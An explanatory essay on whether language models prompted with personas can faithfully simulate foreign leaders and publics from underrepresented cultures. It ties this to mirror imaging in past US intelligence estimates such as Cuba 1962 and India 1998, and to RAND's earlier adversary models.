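# Whether language models can faithfully simulate decision makers from cultures underrepresented in their training data

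## What does it mean to simulate a foreign decision maker?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. If told to answer as the president of another country, it will carry on a conversation in that role. Intelligence analysts, war-gamers and social scientists now use models this way to study people they cannot easily question, from individual leaders to whole publics. How closely the answers match what the real people would say or do is an open question. It is hardest to answer for cultures that have little of their own writing in the training data.

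The best-known example is a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency spent two years developing it, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. CIA analysts have long used secret reports and public material to write profiles that help predict foreign leaders' behaviour. An American policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, as Martin notes in *AI and Expertise* (2026), and depends on intelligence officers for an account of them. Unlike a written profile, a virtual leader can answer follow-up questions.

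Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* reports that the CIA gave no details of the underlying technology or of any contractors, so nobody outside the agency can judge how accurate the virtual leaders are. Speaking of generative AI in general, Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told a reporter that analysts must be able to mark with absolute certainty where their information comes from (Fortune, 2024). Unless the tool attaches its sources, analysts cannot do this for a virtual president's statements, which may draw on a speech, a hostile biography or a novel. The agency has nonetheless come to rely more on AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and plans for AI tools that will draft key judgements for analysts.

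### From text prediction to persona

Developers build a modern model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of human writing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the result as a conditional probability distribution,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

which gives the probability of each possible next token in light of all the tokens so far. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Good prediction takes more than grammar. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a system needs some model of Obama, much as an author needs a grasp of what the characters in a story want. Pretraining therefore leaves behind a large stock of characters, or personas. Researchers call a model at this stage a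 base model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this training selects one persona, the helpful assistant, and refines it.

A persona prompt is an instruction, given after training, that tells the model to answer as a described person, group or leader. It doesn't change the model's weights. In the notation above, it only adds to the context, so the program samples from P(answer | persona, question) instead of P(answer | question). The analyst can use the prompt to supply facts and to shift the answer towards a character the model has already learned, but no short prompt can supply a character for which pretraining provided no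 material.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined whether a model playing a character internally represents that character's beliefs as true. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was cast as 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. With a prompt alone, it gave the right identity in every test. But prompting had little effect on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and scores statements as true or false. The scores changed little for false claims the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light. Even fine-tuning the model's weights on 300 in-character answers moved those scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When a later question depended on the character's mistaken belief, the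 fine-tuned model reasoned from that belief about a third of the time.

Leaders act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. A model simulating a leader could express the leader's misreading of an enemy but still base the leader's next move on a better-informed picture of events.

The model also doesn't settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to "think of" an object, plays to the end and then regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it never fixed on one. Similarly, when a virtual prime minister refuses to withdraw troops, that reply is one sample from a distribution, and a second sample may offer talks. An analyst who reads only one reply can easily mistake it for a settled view.

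### A public, an elite group, a named leader

To simulate a public, a researcher prompts a model with many personas (a 40-year-old teacher in Lagos, a retired farmer in Hunan) and uses its answers in place of human responses. This method is called silicon sampling. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the totals, which the researcher checks against a real survey of thousands of people.

Members of an elite group, such as a parliament, a general staff or a party's central committee, differ from the general public because they have been selected, know things the public does not, and face discipline from above. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members of that parliament on 47 important votes from 2024. Their main prompt gave each member's name, age, country, national party and European group,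 along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best model reached a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always guessing the majority vote. The persona made a difference, since the same model without one voted in favour of all but four of the 47 proposals. Even with personas, the model almost never predicted an abstention, which is often a strategic choice, and it did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. Few elites are as well documented as the European Parliament, which holds public debates and publishes roll calls, and there is no comparable record for the leadership of a closed one-party state or the commanders of a militia.

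Simulating a named leader involves no averaging across people, and there are few consequential decisions to check a prediction against. *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used unusually rich material, every tweet that serving members of Congress had sent during their terms. The models produced tweets largely indistinguishable from the members' own, and the team also used them to predict roll-call votes, as Garely recounts in *Has China cloned your congressman?*. Garely, writing about a congresswoman's claim, made without evidence, that China keeps such twins of every American legislator, concedes that a machine trained on public data will reproduce the version of a politician that the politician and a staff of advisers have manufactured. Convincingly imitating a leader's voice is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the leader's decisions,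 because the public record captures voice better than it captures anything else about a leader.

### Two senses of "underrepresented"

A culture can be missing from training data because the data includes little writing by its members, or it can be present mainly through outsiders' descriptions. Much of the confusion about which countries a model has learned about comes from failing to distinguish these two cases.

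Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, explain why more text alone does not solve the problem of outside description. People rarely state their identity in what they write. Text that does name a group is at least as likely to come from an outsider, so a prompt that names the group tends to draw on text about the group rather than text by its members. The team compared four models with 3,200 human participants in the United States, some answering as themselves and some imitating a group to which they did not belong. On a question about what life is like for the group, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For a White person the figure was 23 of 24. White Americans have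 written a great deal of text, but they seldom write about being White, while others do.

Those are American identity groups, and the models date from 2023. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) come closer to comparing countries in *InsideOut*. They had five models write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten cultures, then used another model to judge whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. Depending on the model that wrote the scripts, the reporter was judged an outsider in 5 to 21 per cent of those set in the United States, 42 to 52 per cent for China, 42 to 62 per cent for Russia and 73 to 94 per cent for Papua New Guinea. The two models from Chinese developers followed the same pattern, with outsider reporters in 45 and 52 per cent of their scripts set in China and 9 and 21 per cent of those set in the United States. All five models were small or are now old,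 so the exact figures should not carry over to current systems.

China and Russia have plenty of text, including enormous literatures, newspapers and online arguments of their own. Their leaders also leave a large written record. Engadget's *Sure, why not* mentions more than a dozen books attributed to Xi Jinping and describes a Chinese chatbot built on his political thought. The problem in such cases is which text the model draws on. An English prompt may bring up foreign commentary instead of domestic debate, and the official record may be a poor guide to what the leadership discusses in private.

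Ordinary North Koreans contribute almost nothing to the open internet, so a model simulating a North Korean decision maker has to rely mainly on what outsiders write about the country and on the official line in its state media. Both are written for a purpose. An armed movement that has issued only a handful of communiqués provides even less official material, and the model has to fill in the role from journalism, accounts of other movements and fiction. Its answers will still be fluent, which makes the gap hard to notice. The gap also leaves room for mirror imaging, the assumption that a foreign actor reasons and weighs trade-offs as the analyst would. A better prompt might bring out neglected Chinese or Russian writing, but it cannot fill this gap because the writing does not exist.

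### Five levels of fidelity

Fidelity means agreement between simulated and real responses, but the term is of little use unless we specify the level at which they agree. For example, a model might answer as each of a hundred people who share an office thermostat, with the office representing the country.

| Level | What has to agree | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Country average | The mean answer | Real and simulated staff both want 21 °C on average |
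| Spread | How widely, and in what pattern, answers differ | In both, half want 19 °C and half want 23 °C |
| Individual | Each person's own answer | Maria wants 19 °C and Tom 23 °C, and the model has them that way round |
| Response to a change | How answers move when circumstances do | When the heating bill doubles, both sets of answers fall by one degree |
| Decision | What the person or body in charge does | The manager sets the dial to 20 °C, as the model predicted |

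A simulation can satisfy any row and still fail the next one. If a hundred simulated workers all ask for 21 °C, they can match the real average exactly but show none of the disagreement. If the simulation swaps the workers who want 19 °C with those who want 23 °C, the spread is still correct, but every one of them is wrong. A list copied from last month's survey gets each individual right but doesn't show how they would respond if the bill doubled. The manager's decision depends on things that no staff survey covers, such as the boiler contract, her own superior and whoever complained last.

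The levels also do not form a strict hierarchy. Someone who knows only that the manager has chosen 20 °C every winter will probably predict her choice correctly without knowing anything about the staff. Such predictions tend to remain accurate only until circumstances change, which is usually when an analyst most needs them.

The European Parliament results show the same problem in real data. Kreutner and colleagues' best model identified a European group's majority position in 86 per cent of cases. For the centre-left and progressive groups, whose lines it mostly got right, the remaining errors came largely from members who broke with their group, the very people of interest to anyone looking for a split. When the team replaced the debate speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite side, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. They also found that national party was the strongest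 predictor of a vote. Together, these results suggest that much of the model's accuracy came from party labels, which work well only as long as members follow their parties.

### Role-play and forecast

An analyst can ask a model to role-play a leader ("you are this leader, act") or to forecast what the leader will do, and the choice changes the results. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found both approaches in the research literature. Some prompts have the model respond as a person ("You are a Hispanic woman"), and others have it respond about one ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). A third kind sets up an interview for the model to continue. In their tests, the format affected both how stereotyped the answers were and how well they matched real opinion.

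*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared role-play and forecasting directly. It tested three open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 59 economic questions from a survey of Americans. For role-play, the model answered each question many times in free text as a respondent, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four answer options. For the forecast, the model directly stated the percentage of respondents who would choose each option. One measure of error was total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the real one.

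The largest post-trained model had an error of 0.43 in role-play and 0.19 in forecasting. Its role-play was less accurate than simply assuming all four options are equally popular, which gives an error of 0.27. The base version did better at role-play (0.27) and a little worse at forecasting (0.22). Base models were more accurate at role-play in all three pairs, and post-trained models were more accurate at forecasting in two. The sorting step adds noise, but both kinds of model went through it, so it hardly explains the difference between them. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested only at forecasting, had the lowest error, at 0.14. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), had already found that a model can describe a group's opinions more accurately than it can simulate answers drawn from them.

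This is a problem for a tool such as the CIA's, which is publicly described as role-play and was most likely built on a post-trained model. Still, the evidence concerns Americans' opinions, and simulating a leader's decisions requires a different level of fidelity. In studies with people, acting out the roles has predicted decisions better than thinking about them. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and other students to imagine themselves as the parties to nine conflicts and predict what those parties would decide. This did not improve their accuracy. When groups of novices played the parties and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. In a related experiment on five conflicts, which Armstrong described to Knowledge at Wharton, unaided participants were right 27 per cent of the time and role players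 61 per cent.

Role-play probably worked for people because they interacted with opponents who had their own aims. A language model playing a president in a chat window interacts only with the analyst. Programs such as Snow Globe, in which language models play out a war game, come closer to the conditions the human players had.

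## What is mirror imaging, and what did it do to past intelligence estimates?

The US government has declassified several cases in which intelligence analysts badly mispredicted the decisions of foreign leaders, and mirror imaging is one of the standard explanations. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes how an analyst who doesn't know how the other side thinks fills the gap by assuming that it will do what the United States would do in its place. A sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is a sign of mirror imaging. The book collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, and it draws its cases from their work.

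In 1977, US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, particularly those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. They were judging South Africa's interests from an American point of view. The South African government saw its interests differently and built several nuclear weapons, which it later gave up. Heuer accepts that analysts with no insight into a foreign government may have to rely on mirror imaging, but thinks the resulting judgements deserve very little confidence.

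### Mirror imaging, rationality and missing information

People often run mirror imaging together with the assumption that foreign leaders are rational. The CIA's school for analysts did so in 2005, when it put the two in a single entry on a list of common errors, as Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, reports. A little algebra helps to separate them. Suppose a leader is thinking of placing missiles near a rival. Let G be what the leader gains if the rival puts up with it, L what the leader loses if the rival forces a retreat, and p the probability, in the leader's own estimation, that the rival will put up with it. A leader who weighs costs against benefits goes ahead when

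pG > (1 − p)L.

If the loss L would be three times as large as the gain G, the probability of success p has to exceed 0.75 for a rational leader to act. Assuming rationality commits an analyst only to that inequality, and the analyst still has to find out what G, L and p are for this leader. Mirror imaging means filling in those values with what U.S. officials would gain, what they would fear to lose, and what they know about the rival's temper. An analyst who only lacks information can admit it by giving a wide range for the values.

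Analysts mirror-image mostly where information is missing, so the two problems tend to occur together, though they need different remedies. More spies and satellites will narrow a range that the analyst knows is wide, but they do little to help an analyst who hasn't noticed that one of the values is a guess.

The algebra also shows why Heuer distrusts the word "irrational". A move that makes no sense with American values of G, L and p may make sense with the leader's own. When analysts conclude that a foreign government is acting against its own interests, Heuer suspects that they have often projected American values onto it.

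### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began carrying arms to Cuba in unusual quantities. Amy Zegart, in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), puts the number of deliveries between mid-July and early September at about 70, three to four times the total for the first half of the year. The US intelligence agencies gave their joint view of what the Soviet Union was up to in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), better known as Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62. The board that represented the agencies approved it on 19 September, with no dissents. Its conclusions, together with passages from the body that a CIA officer quoted two months later (Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*), allow us to follow the drafters' reasoning:

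1. The Soviet Union values Cuba mainly for political reasons. The main purpose of the build-up is therefore to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it, which both Cubans and Soviets believe to be a real danger.
2. Stronger Cuban defences and threats of Soviet retaliation serve this purpose. An offensive base would defeat it, since it might bring on the American intervention that Moscow wants to deter.
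3. Moscow may be tempted to add weapons that it can pass off as defensive, such as light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles. Whether it does so will depend on how it expects the United States to react.
4. Medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would bring a considerable military advantage, because the Soviet Union has few intercontinental missiles.
5. But Moscow has never stationed such missiles even in its satellite states. To put them in Cuba would mean running far greater risks than it has accepted so far.
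6. Soviet leaders might see great political value in defying the United States in this way. They would almost certainly conclude, however, that they could not do it without a dangerous American reaction.

The drafters therefore thought the missiles were unlikely. Lehman later worked out that the first missiles had probably arrived between 7 and 15 September, before the board met. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites.

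The drafters reasoned with some care. They began with how the situation looked from Havana and Moscow, and they gave the missile option a fair hearing. Their conclusion depends mainly on the sixth step, where they assumed that Soviet leaders put p close to zero. Even at p = 0.1, the gain from the missiles would have to be nine times the loss from a forced retreat, and hardly any gain could be that large. But what grounds did they have for that assumption?

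### Kent's defence and its critics

Sherman Kent, who headed the board that produced the estimate, answered the question in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for other intelligence officers, starting with the evidence. Human observers in Cuba supplied a thousand or more pieces of information before 14 October, and the CIA's inspector general found eight that could be linked to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of those should have made analysts stop and think, but none of the two or three had reached Washington by 19 September. Analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. Lehman counted 211 reports of missiles in Cuba in the CIA's files from before 1962, all false or mistaken.

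Without direct evidence, the drafters turned to what Kent calls the logic of intent. They reviewed how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises. They considered how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba, and "estimated that the Soviets must be aware of these American attitudes". They therefore judged that Moscow would not take the risk.

Some critics complained that the analysts had failed to put themselves in Soviet shoes. This infuriated Kent, who compared it to telling pastry cooks about flour. The first rule of intelligence analysis was to see the world as the other side saw it, and to do this the agencies employed people who had spent years studying the Soviet Union.

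Yet the article then lists what the estimators assumed about "the other man": he is in his right mind, he cannot decide on a whim because he must at least consult advisers, he knows his country's traditional interests and the policies that serve them, and his embassies and spies keep him well informed. Kent believed that these assumptions had yielded correct estimates in hundreds of cases, and that no method could foresee when a leader would depart from them. Of the Soviet leader's decision in this case, he wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even found some vindication in the outcome, since the analysts had been right about how the United States would react and Khrushchev had been wrong.

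 The question was never how Americans would react, but how Khrushchev expected them to. The drafters gave him their own knowledge of American opinion.

Kent came close to seeing this at the end of the article, which discusses how information reached the Kremlin. He suspected that Soviet leaders trusted stolen documents over reports from their ambassador in Washington, and so may have missed a mood that anyone could have picked up from the newspapers. If so, the fourth assumption was false, and the agencies could have looked into it before September 1962.

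When Smith reviewed the article for the CIA in 2007, he concluded that Kent and his colleagues had never examined their model of a Soviet decision maker. He called it "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor", one who understood American public opinion and the pressures on American policymakers. He found no sign that anyone had challenged the assumption that Moscow knew how Americans felt about Castro. He suggested that if someone had, Washington might have spelled out its feelings to the Soviets. The timing makes it doubtful that this would have prevented the crisis. President Kennedy issued public warnings on 4 and 13 September, but by Zegart's account Khrushchev had made the decision in May or June.

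The historian Raymond Garthoff instead blamed the analysts' lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that they didn't appreciate how strong and how important the Soviet motives of defence and deterrence were. His explanation concerns G, whereas Smith's concerns p. The drafters had named the right motive in their first step, but they assumed that only conventional defences could serve it. Kent concedes that they never asked whether Moscow might see long-range missiles as an even stronger deterrent. According to Smith, Khrushchev did see them that way, calculating that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational.

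Mirror imaging doesn't explain every error in the estimate. Lehman also faulted it for giving too little weight to the speed of the build-up and the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new installations. The drafters had argued from precedent but overlooked the latest one. A month earlier, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, six submarines with Soviet crews had gone on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. This was an ordinary mistake about evidence that even an analyst with perfect empathy could have made.

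The drafters also lacked information. They believed that there were about 4,000 Soviet military personnel in Cuba and that a missile base would need conspicuously more. Zegart gives the true figure as 41,900, which the United States did not learn for another 25 years. She puts much of the blame on the way the agencies were organised, because clues were scattered among offices that did not share them. The government, nervous after one U-2 strayed over Soviet territory and another was lost over China, also kept new flights away from known anti-aircraft missile sites. But Lehman calculated that no photograph could have shown missile equipment at the first site, San Cristóbal, before 17 September. Bolder flights could therefore hardly have prevented the mistaken estimate, though they might have corrected it within days.

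The one recorded dissenter was the CIA's director, John McCone. On 10 September he cabled from his holiday on the French Riviera that he found it hard to explain such extensive and costly air defences unless they were there to hide something like medium-range missiles from American planes. A month earlier he had remarked that Moscow could justify missiles in Cuba by pointing to American ones in Italy and Turkey. This comparison was itself a kind of mirror imaging, and it helped him reach the right answer. But he did not assume that Soviet leaders saw the risks as Washington did. On 20 September he cabled that they might take unexpected risks because a base in Cuba would be so valuable in bargaining over other parts of the world.

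### India, May 1998

On 11 May 1998 India began a series of nuclear tests that US intelligence had not predicted, even though the governing party had publicly declared its interest in nuclear weapons. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had come to power in March, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" (Best, 1998, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*). The director of central intelligence gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong.

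Jeremiah's report remains secret, but he presented its main findings to the press on 2 June. He said that both intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed that everybody else would "work like we work". In his account, people in Washington expected the BJP to drop its campaign promises once it faced the realities of office, as American politicians often do. They also could not see why a government would give up economic benefits by testing. The party meant what it had said, and Jeremiah thought that its previous spell in government, which had lasted only 13 days, had given it a reason to hurry.

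Jeremiah also named other causes, including weak human sources and images that nobody had time to examine. When a reporter asked how far this was an American failure and how far an Indian success at keeping a secret, he answered "about equal". Few people in the Indian government knew of the plan, and Indian leaders had told American visitors that they were reviewing security policy and would do nothing hasty. US satellites watched the test site regularly but not constantly, according to Best, and the Indians took care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect. They may have learned how from the Americans, who had protested about preparations at the same site in 1995 and in doing so had probably revealed some of what they could see.

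Mirror imaging was probably only part of the reason India's 1998 tests surprised the agencies. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, had also surprised them, and the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) attributed that failure mainly to low priority and poor communication. The analysts and estimators may each have assumed that one of the others was mainly responsible for producing hard evidence of India's intentions, and none of them asked the photographic centre to study images that the agencies had specifically requested. The agencies could evidently miss an Indian test even when mirror imaging played little part. In 1998, however, the manifesto was public, and analysts needed some reason to discount it, which they found in their assumptions about how politicians behave. The most reasonable conclusion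 is that mirror imaging made the agencies less alert, while Indian secrecy and thin collection deprived them of evidence that might have alerted them again.

Heuer's treatment of the case shows how imprecise the label is. He cites Jeremiah's finding as an instance of mirror imaging, but elsewhere in the book he uses the belief that sanctions would deter India to illustrate the human tendency to overestimate one's influence over others. These are different mistakes, because an analyst may know that Indian leaders think differently from American ones and still overrate the force of American threats.

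### Iran and Israel

According to Heuer, analysts who expected the Shah of Iran to survive the 1978 protests against him relied on two general propositions: that an authoritarian ruler will use force if he has to, and that popular agitation cannot overthrow a ruler who has the full support of effective security forces. Many Iran specialists held to this view for months after the evidence had begun to contradict it.

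It is hard to call this mirror imaging, because the analysts did not assume the Shah would act like an American president. They expected him to fit their theory of how dictators behave, and Heuer himself treats the case as an example of theory blinding people to evidence. If anything, the specialists made the Shah too foreign by treating him as a typical dictator rather than a particular man who might hesitate.

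Israel in 1973 is a more mixed case. Israeli intelligence believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. That may have been projection, since a country that relies on its air force would naturally suppose that its enemies need one too. But Heuer cites the case to make a different point, taken from the political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi. In all five surprise attacks that Ben-Zvi studied, analysts favored their strategic assumptions over reports of enemy preparations whenever the two conflicted. On this view, the origin of the Israeli assumption mattered less than the failure to revise it as contrary reports came in, and an assumption drawn from sound evidence about Arab thinking could have done the same damage.

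### How much can post-mortems prove?

All of these cases come from inquiries into failure, which limits what we can learn from them. Suppose analysts mirror-image in nine estimates out of ten, and it makes no difference to their accuracy. Reviewers who look only at failures will still find it in nine out of ten of them, and will naturally blame it. To show that mirror imaging does harm, we would need to know how often it occurs in estimates that turn out to be right.

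Heuer describes an experiment on this mistake. Nurses looked at 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to a disease. In one version the two were unrelated, yet 18 of the 19 participants saw a relationship. More than half had relied only on the cards that showed both the symptom and the disease. Post-mortems of intelligence failures similarly supply cases in which mirror imaging and a failed estimate occurred together.

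Mirror imaging may have led to correct estimates in many other cases. Kent's office produced between 50 and 80 national estimates a year, and he claimed that the assumptions that failed in Cuba had served well in hundreds of others. He was defending his own record, so his claim deserves some skepticism, but nobody has done the count that would refute it. The failures that get discussed are also a skewed sample. Davis (2016), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, observes that analysts' failure to foresee welcome events, such as the collapse of East Germany, gets little public attention.

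Hindsight also distorts how people judge past estimates. In experiments that Heuer reports, people read a short account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who had been told that the British won put the likelihood of a British victory at 57.2 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent among those who did not know the result, although the researchers had asked them to judge from the same facts. Over six such experiments, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent likelihood, and warning people about the effect did not remove it. The participants were students, but Heuer saw no reason to think that intelligence professionals would do better. A reviewer who knows that the missiles were in Cuba will find Khrushchev's reasoning easier to reconstruct than it was in September 1962, and will judge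 the analysts more harshly for failing to reconstruct it.

A judgement can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable, as Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Kent remembered the verdict on missiles as "highly unlikely". If that meant one chance in ten, then such events should happen one time in ten, and a single surprise proves very little. Checking analysts' accuracy requires many judgements, to see whether the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. But important events in national security are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and the judgements that matter most are often classified. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue for keeping such scores anyway, because the alternative is to blame agencies in turn for missed warnings and for false alarms, which pushes them from one error towards the other.

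The Cuban estimate still deserves criticism, and not only because it turned out to be wrong. Kent's own article sets out the assumption about Soviet knowledge and gives no sign that anyone tested it. But we can't tell from the record how often mirror imaging misleads analysts, or how much more accurate they would be if they avoided it.

### The opposite error

Assuming that foreigners are different can also mislead analysts. Heuer points out that people tend to explain their own actions by their situation and other people's actions by their character. He suggests that Soviet leaders would have seen their invasion of Afghanistan as a response to dangers on their border, while American observers were inclined to see it as the act of an expansionist regime. An analyst who explains an adversary's actions by character overestimates how different the adversary is, and will expect aggression or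 fanaticism from a government that is only reacting to its circumstances.

Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, which included some former communists, and told it to think like the Soviet leadership. Its members soon became enthusiastic dialecticians and gave every problem an "impeccable" Marxist solution. Kent remarks that Stalin or Khrushchev would not have considered these solutions. The team had learned Marxist doctrine, but doctrine was only one influence on the Soviet leaders' decisions.

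Expertise has its own danger, because specialists can come to see the world as the leaders of the country they study do. During the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists tended to think that the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists blamed Russian arrogance. Each group had overcome mirror imaging so thoroughly that it had adopted the prejudices of the country it studied. This may have helped the Soviet specialists predict what Moscow would do next, but it did not help them judge who had started the fighting.

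Before October 1962, Kent's analysts expected Khrushchev to see the risks as they did. Afterwards, Kent attributed the decision to put missiles in Cuba to an "aberrant faction" and a violent departure from normal behaviour. The two errors are similar because Khrushchev was treated first as a sensible Westerner and then as barely explicable, without anyone having established what he actually believed. Zegart finds it odd to blame an adversary for being unpredictable, and notes that one could make the same complaint about China's entry into the Korean War.

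### Premises too obvious to state

Kent knew about mirror imaging and had a staff of experts to guard against it, but he still fell into it. Smith concludes that being aware of a bias is not enough to avoid it, and he wants analysts to write down their assumptions so that others can examine them. Heuer recommends identifying the few assumptions a conclusion depends on and trying to disprove them. He also describes a CIA office that had its reports reviewed by analysts who worked on other countries. These reviewers knew less about the subject but were better at spotting what the specialists took for granted.

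The difficulty is that people write down only the assumptions they know they are making. In 1962 the drafters stated that Soviet leaders would expect a dangerous American reaction. They did not state that Soviet leaders read American opinion as well as the drafters did, presumably because they didn't realize they were assuming it. In 1998 few analysts probably felt the need to argue that politicians don't act on their manifestos.

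A red team, a formal model of a leader built to avoid mirror imaging, or a language model with a persona prompt can all carry such premises when they stand in for the analyst's imagination. Smith's phrase about a Russian-speaking Western rational actor would fit a chatbot that uses a leader's vocabulary and grievances but decides as its default assistant would. Kent's fourth assumption, that the other man is well informed, is especially suspect here. The Llama model cast as Darwin spoke in character without taking on his mistaken beliefs. A virtual Khrushchev that did the same would correctly predict Kennedy's reaction and would not send the missiles to Cuba. To catch the error, an analyst would have to ask the virtual Khrushchev what he thinks the Americans will tolerate, then find out whether the real Khrushchev had any reason to think so.

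## How did analysts model foreign leaders before language models?

Analysts notice their assumptions more easily when they have to write them on a form. Paul Davis (not the Davis who wrote about good analysts), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, spent much of his career designing such forms for foreign leaders. *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (Davis, 2016) reviews three decades of models of Soviet leaders, Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Il and the leaders of al Qaeda. Davis argues that to avoid mirror imaging, a model has to allow for the leader's history, culture, personality and imperfect information as well as the objective situation.

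### Computer models of Soviet leaders

The first leaders Davis modelled were players in a computerised war game. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how the team built them. Because nobody could be sure how the Soviet leadership would behave in a major war, the team planned several versions of it, called "Ivans", and several versions of the American leadership, called "Sams".

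For each Ivan, an analyst wrote a short essay on that Ivan's worldview, strategy, values and temperament. The analyst then filled in a checklist covering matters such as Ivan's willingness to use nuclear weapons, sketched the choices Ivan would see in a few key situations, and turned the result into a large set of if-then rules. Under one rule, an Ivan treated NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war in Europe. In a game, the program assessed the situation, updated its assumptions about the opponent, chose objectives and a war plan, and tested the plan by projecting events forward using Ivan's own perceptions, which could be wrong.

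Davis and colleagues admitted that they had no real experts whose rules they could copy, because there had been few superpower crises and no superpower war. For the same reason, nobody could check an Ivan against a track record.

The whole war-gaming system grew to a million lines of code. Davis recalls, in a paper collected in *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* (Kulick and Davis, 2003), that almost nobody outside RAND ever ran all of it. He concluded that automated leaders cost far too much to build and maintain for the insight they gave, and that their complexity hindered clear thinking. By 1990 he was modelling leaders with diagrams and tables that fitted on a slide.

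### Saddam Hussein in 1990

The slide-sized method is easiest to follow in the case of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Davis and his colleague John Arquilla described two versions of Saddam Hussein, both ruthless, ambitious and short of money. One, which matched the US intelligence agencies' best estimate, was a cautious pragmatist looking for easy gains. The other was impatient and more ambitious, with grandiose goals and contempt for American staying power.

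After the goals, Davis and Arquilla diagrammed the causes and effects that each version of Saddam perceived. In the cautious Saddam's diagram, Iraq's economy suffers from its debts, American trade restrictions, and Kuwaiti oil production, which lowers the price of oil. The ambitious Saddam blames these troubles on a conspiracy by the United States and the Gulf states, and believes that they are keeping him from becoming one of the great men of history. According to Davis (1997), in *Protecting Weak and Medium-Strength States*, nearly all experts would have agreed that every factor in both diagrams mattered, but the prevailing view gave some of them little emotional weight.

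The next step is to list the leader's options and judge the likely, best and worst outcome of each. Davis illustrates this step by modelling an unnamed leader in an unspecified dispute twice, once as cautious and once as ambitious. Each cell below gives the cautious leader's judgement first and the ambitious leader's second.

| Option | Likely outcome | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
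| Bargain and compromise | Marginal / Bad | Good / Marginal | Bad / Very bad | Marginal / Bad |
| Coerce with threats | Bad / Bad | Good / Good | Bad / Bad | Bad / Bad |
| Limited attacks | Bad / Bad | Good / Good | Very bad / Very bad | Bad / Bad |
| Full-scale invasion | Bad / Good | Very good / Very good | Very bad / Very bad | Bad / Good |

The cautious leader bargains, while the ambitious one invades. They agree on the best and worst outcomes an invasion could bring, but disagree on the most likely outcome and on whether a compromise is tolerable.

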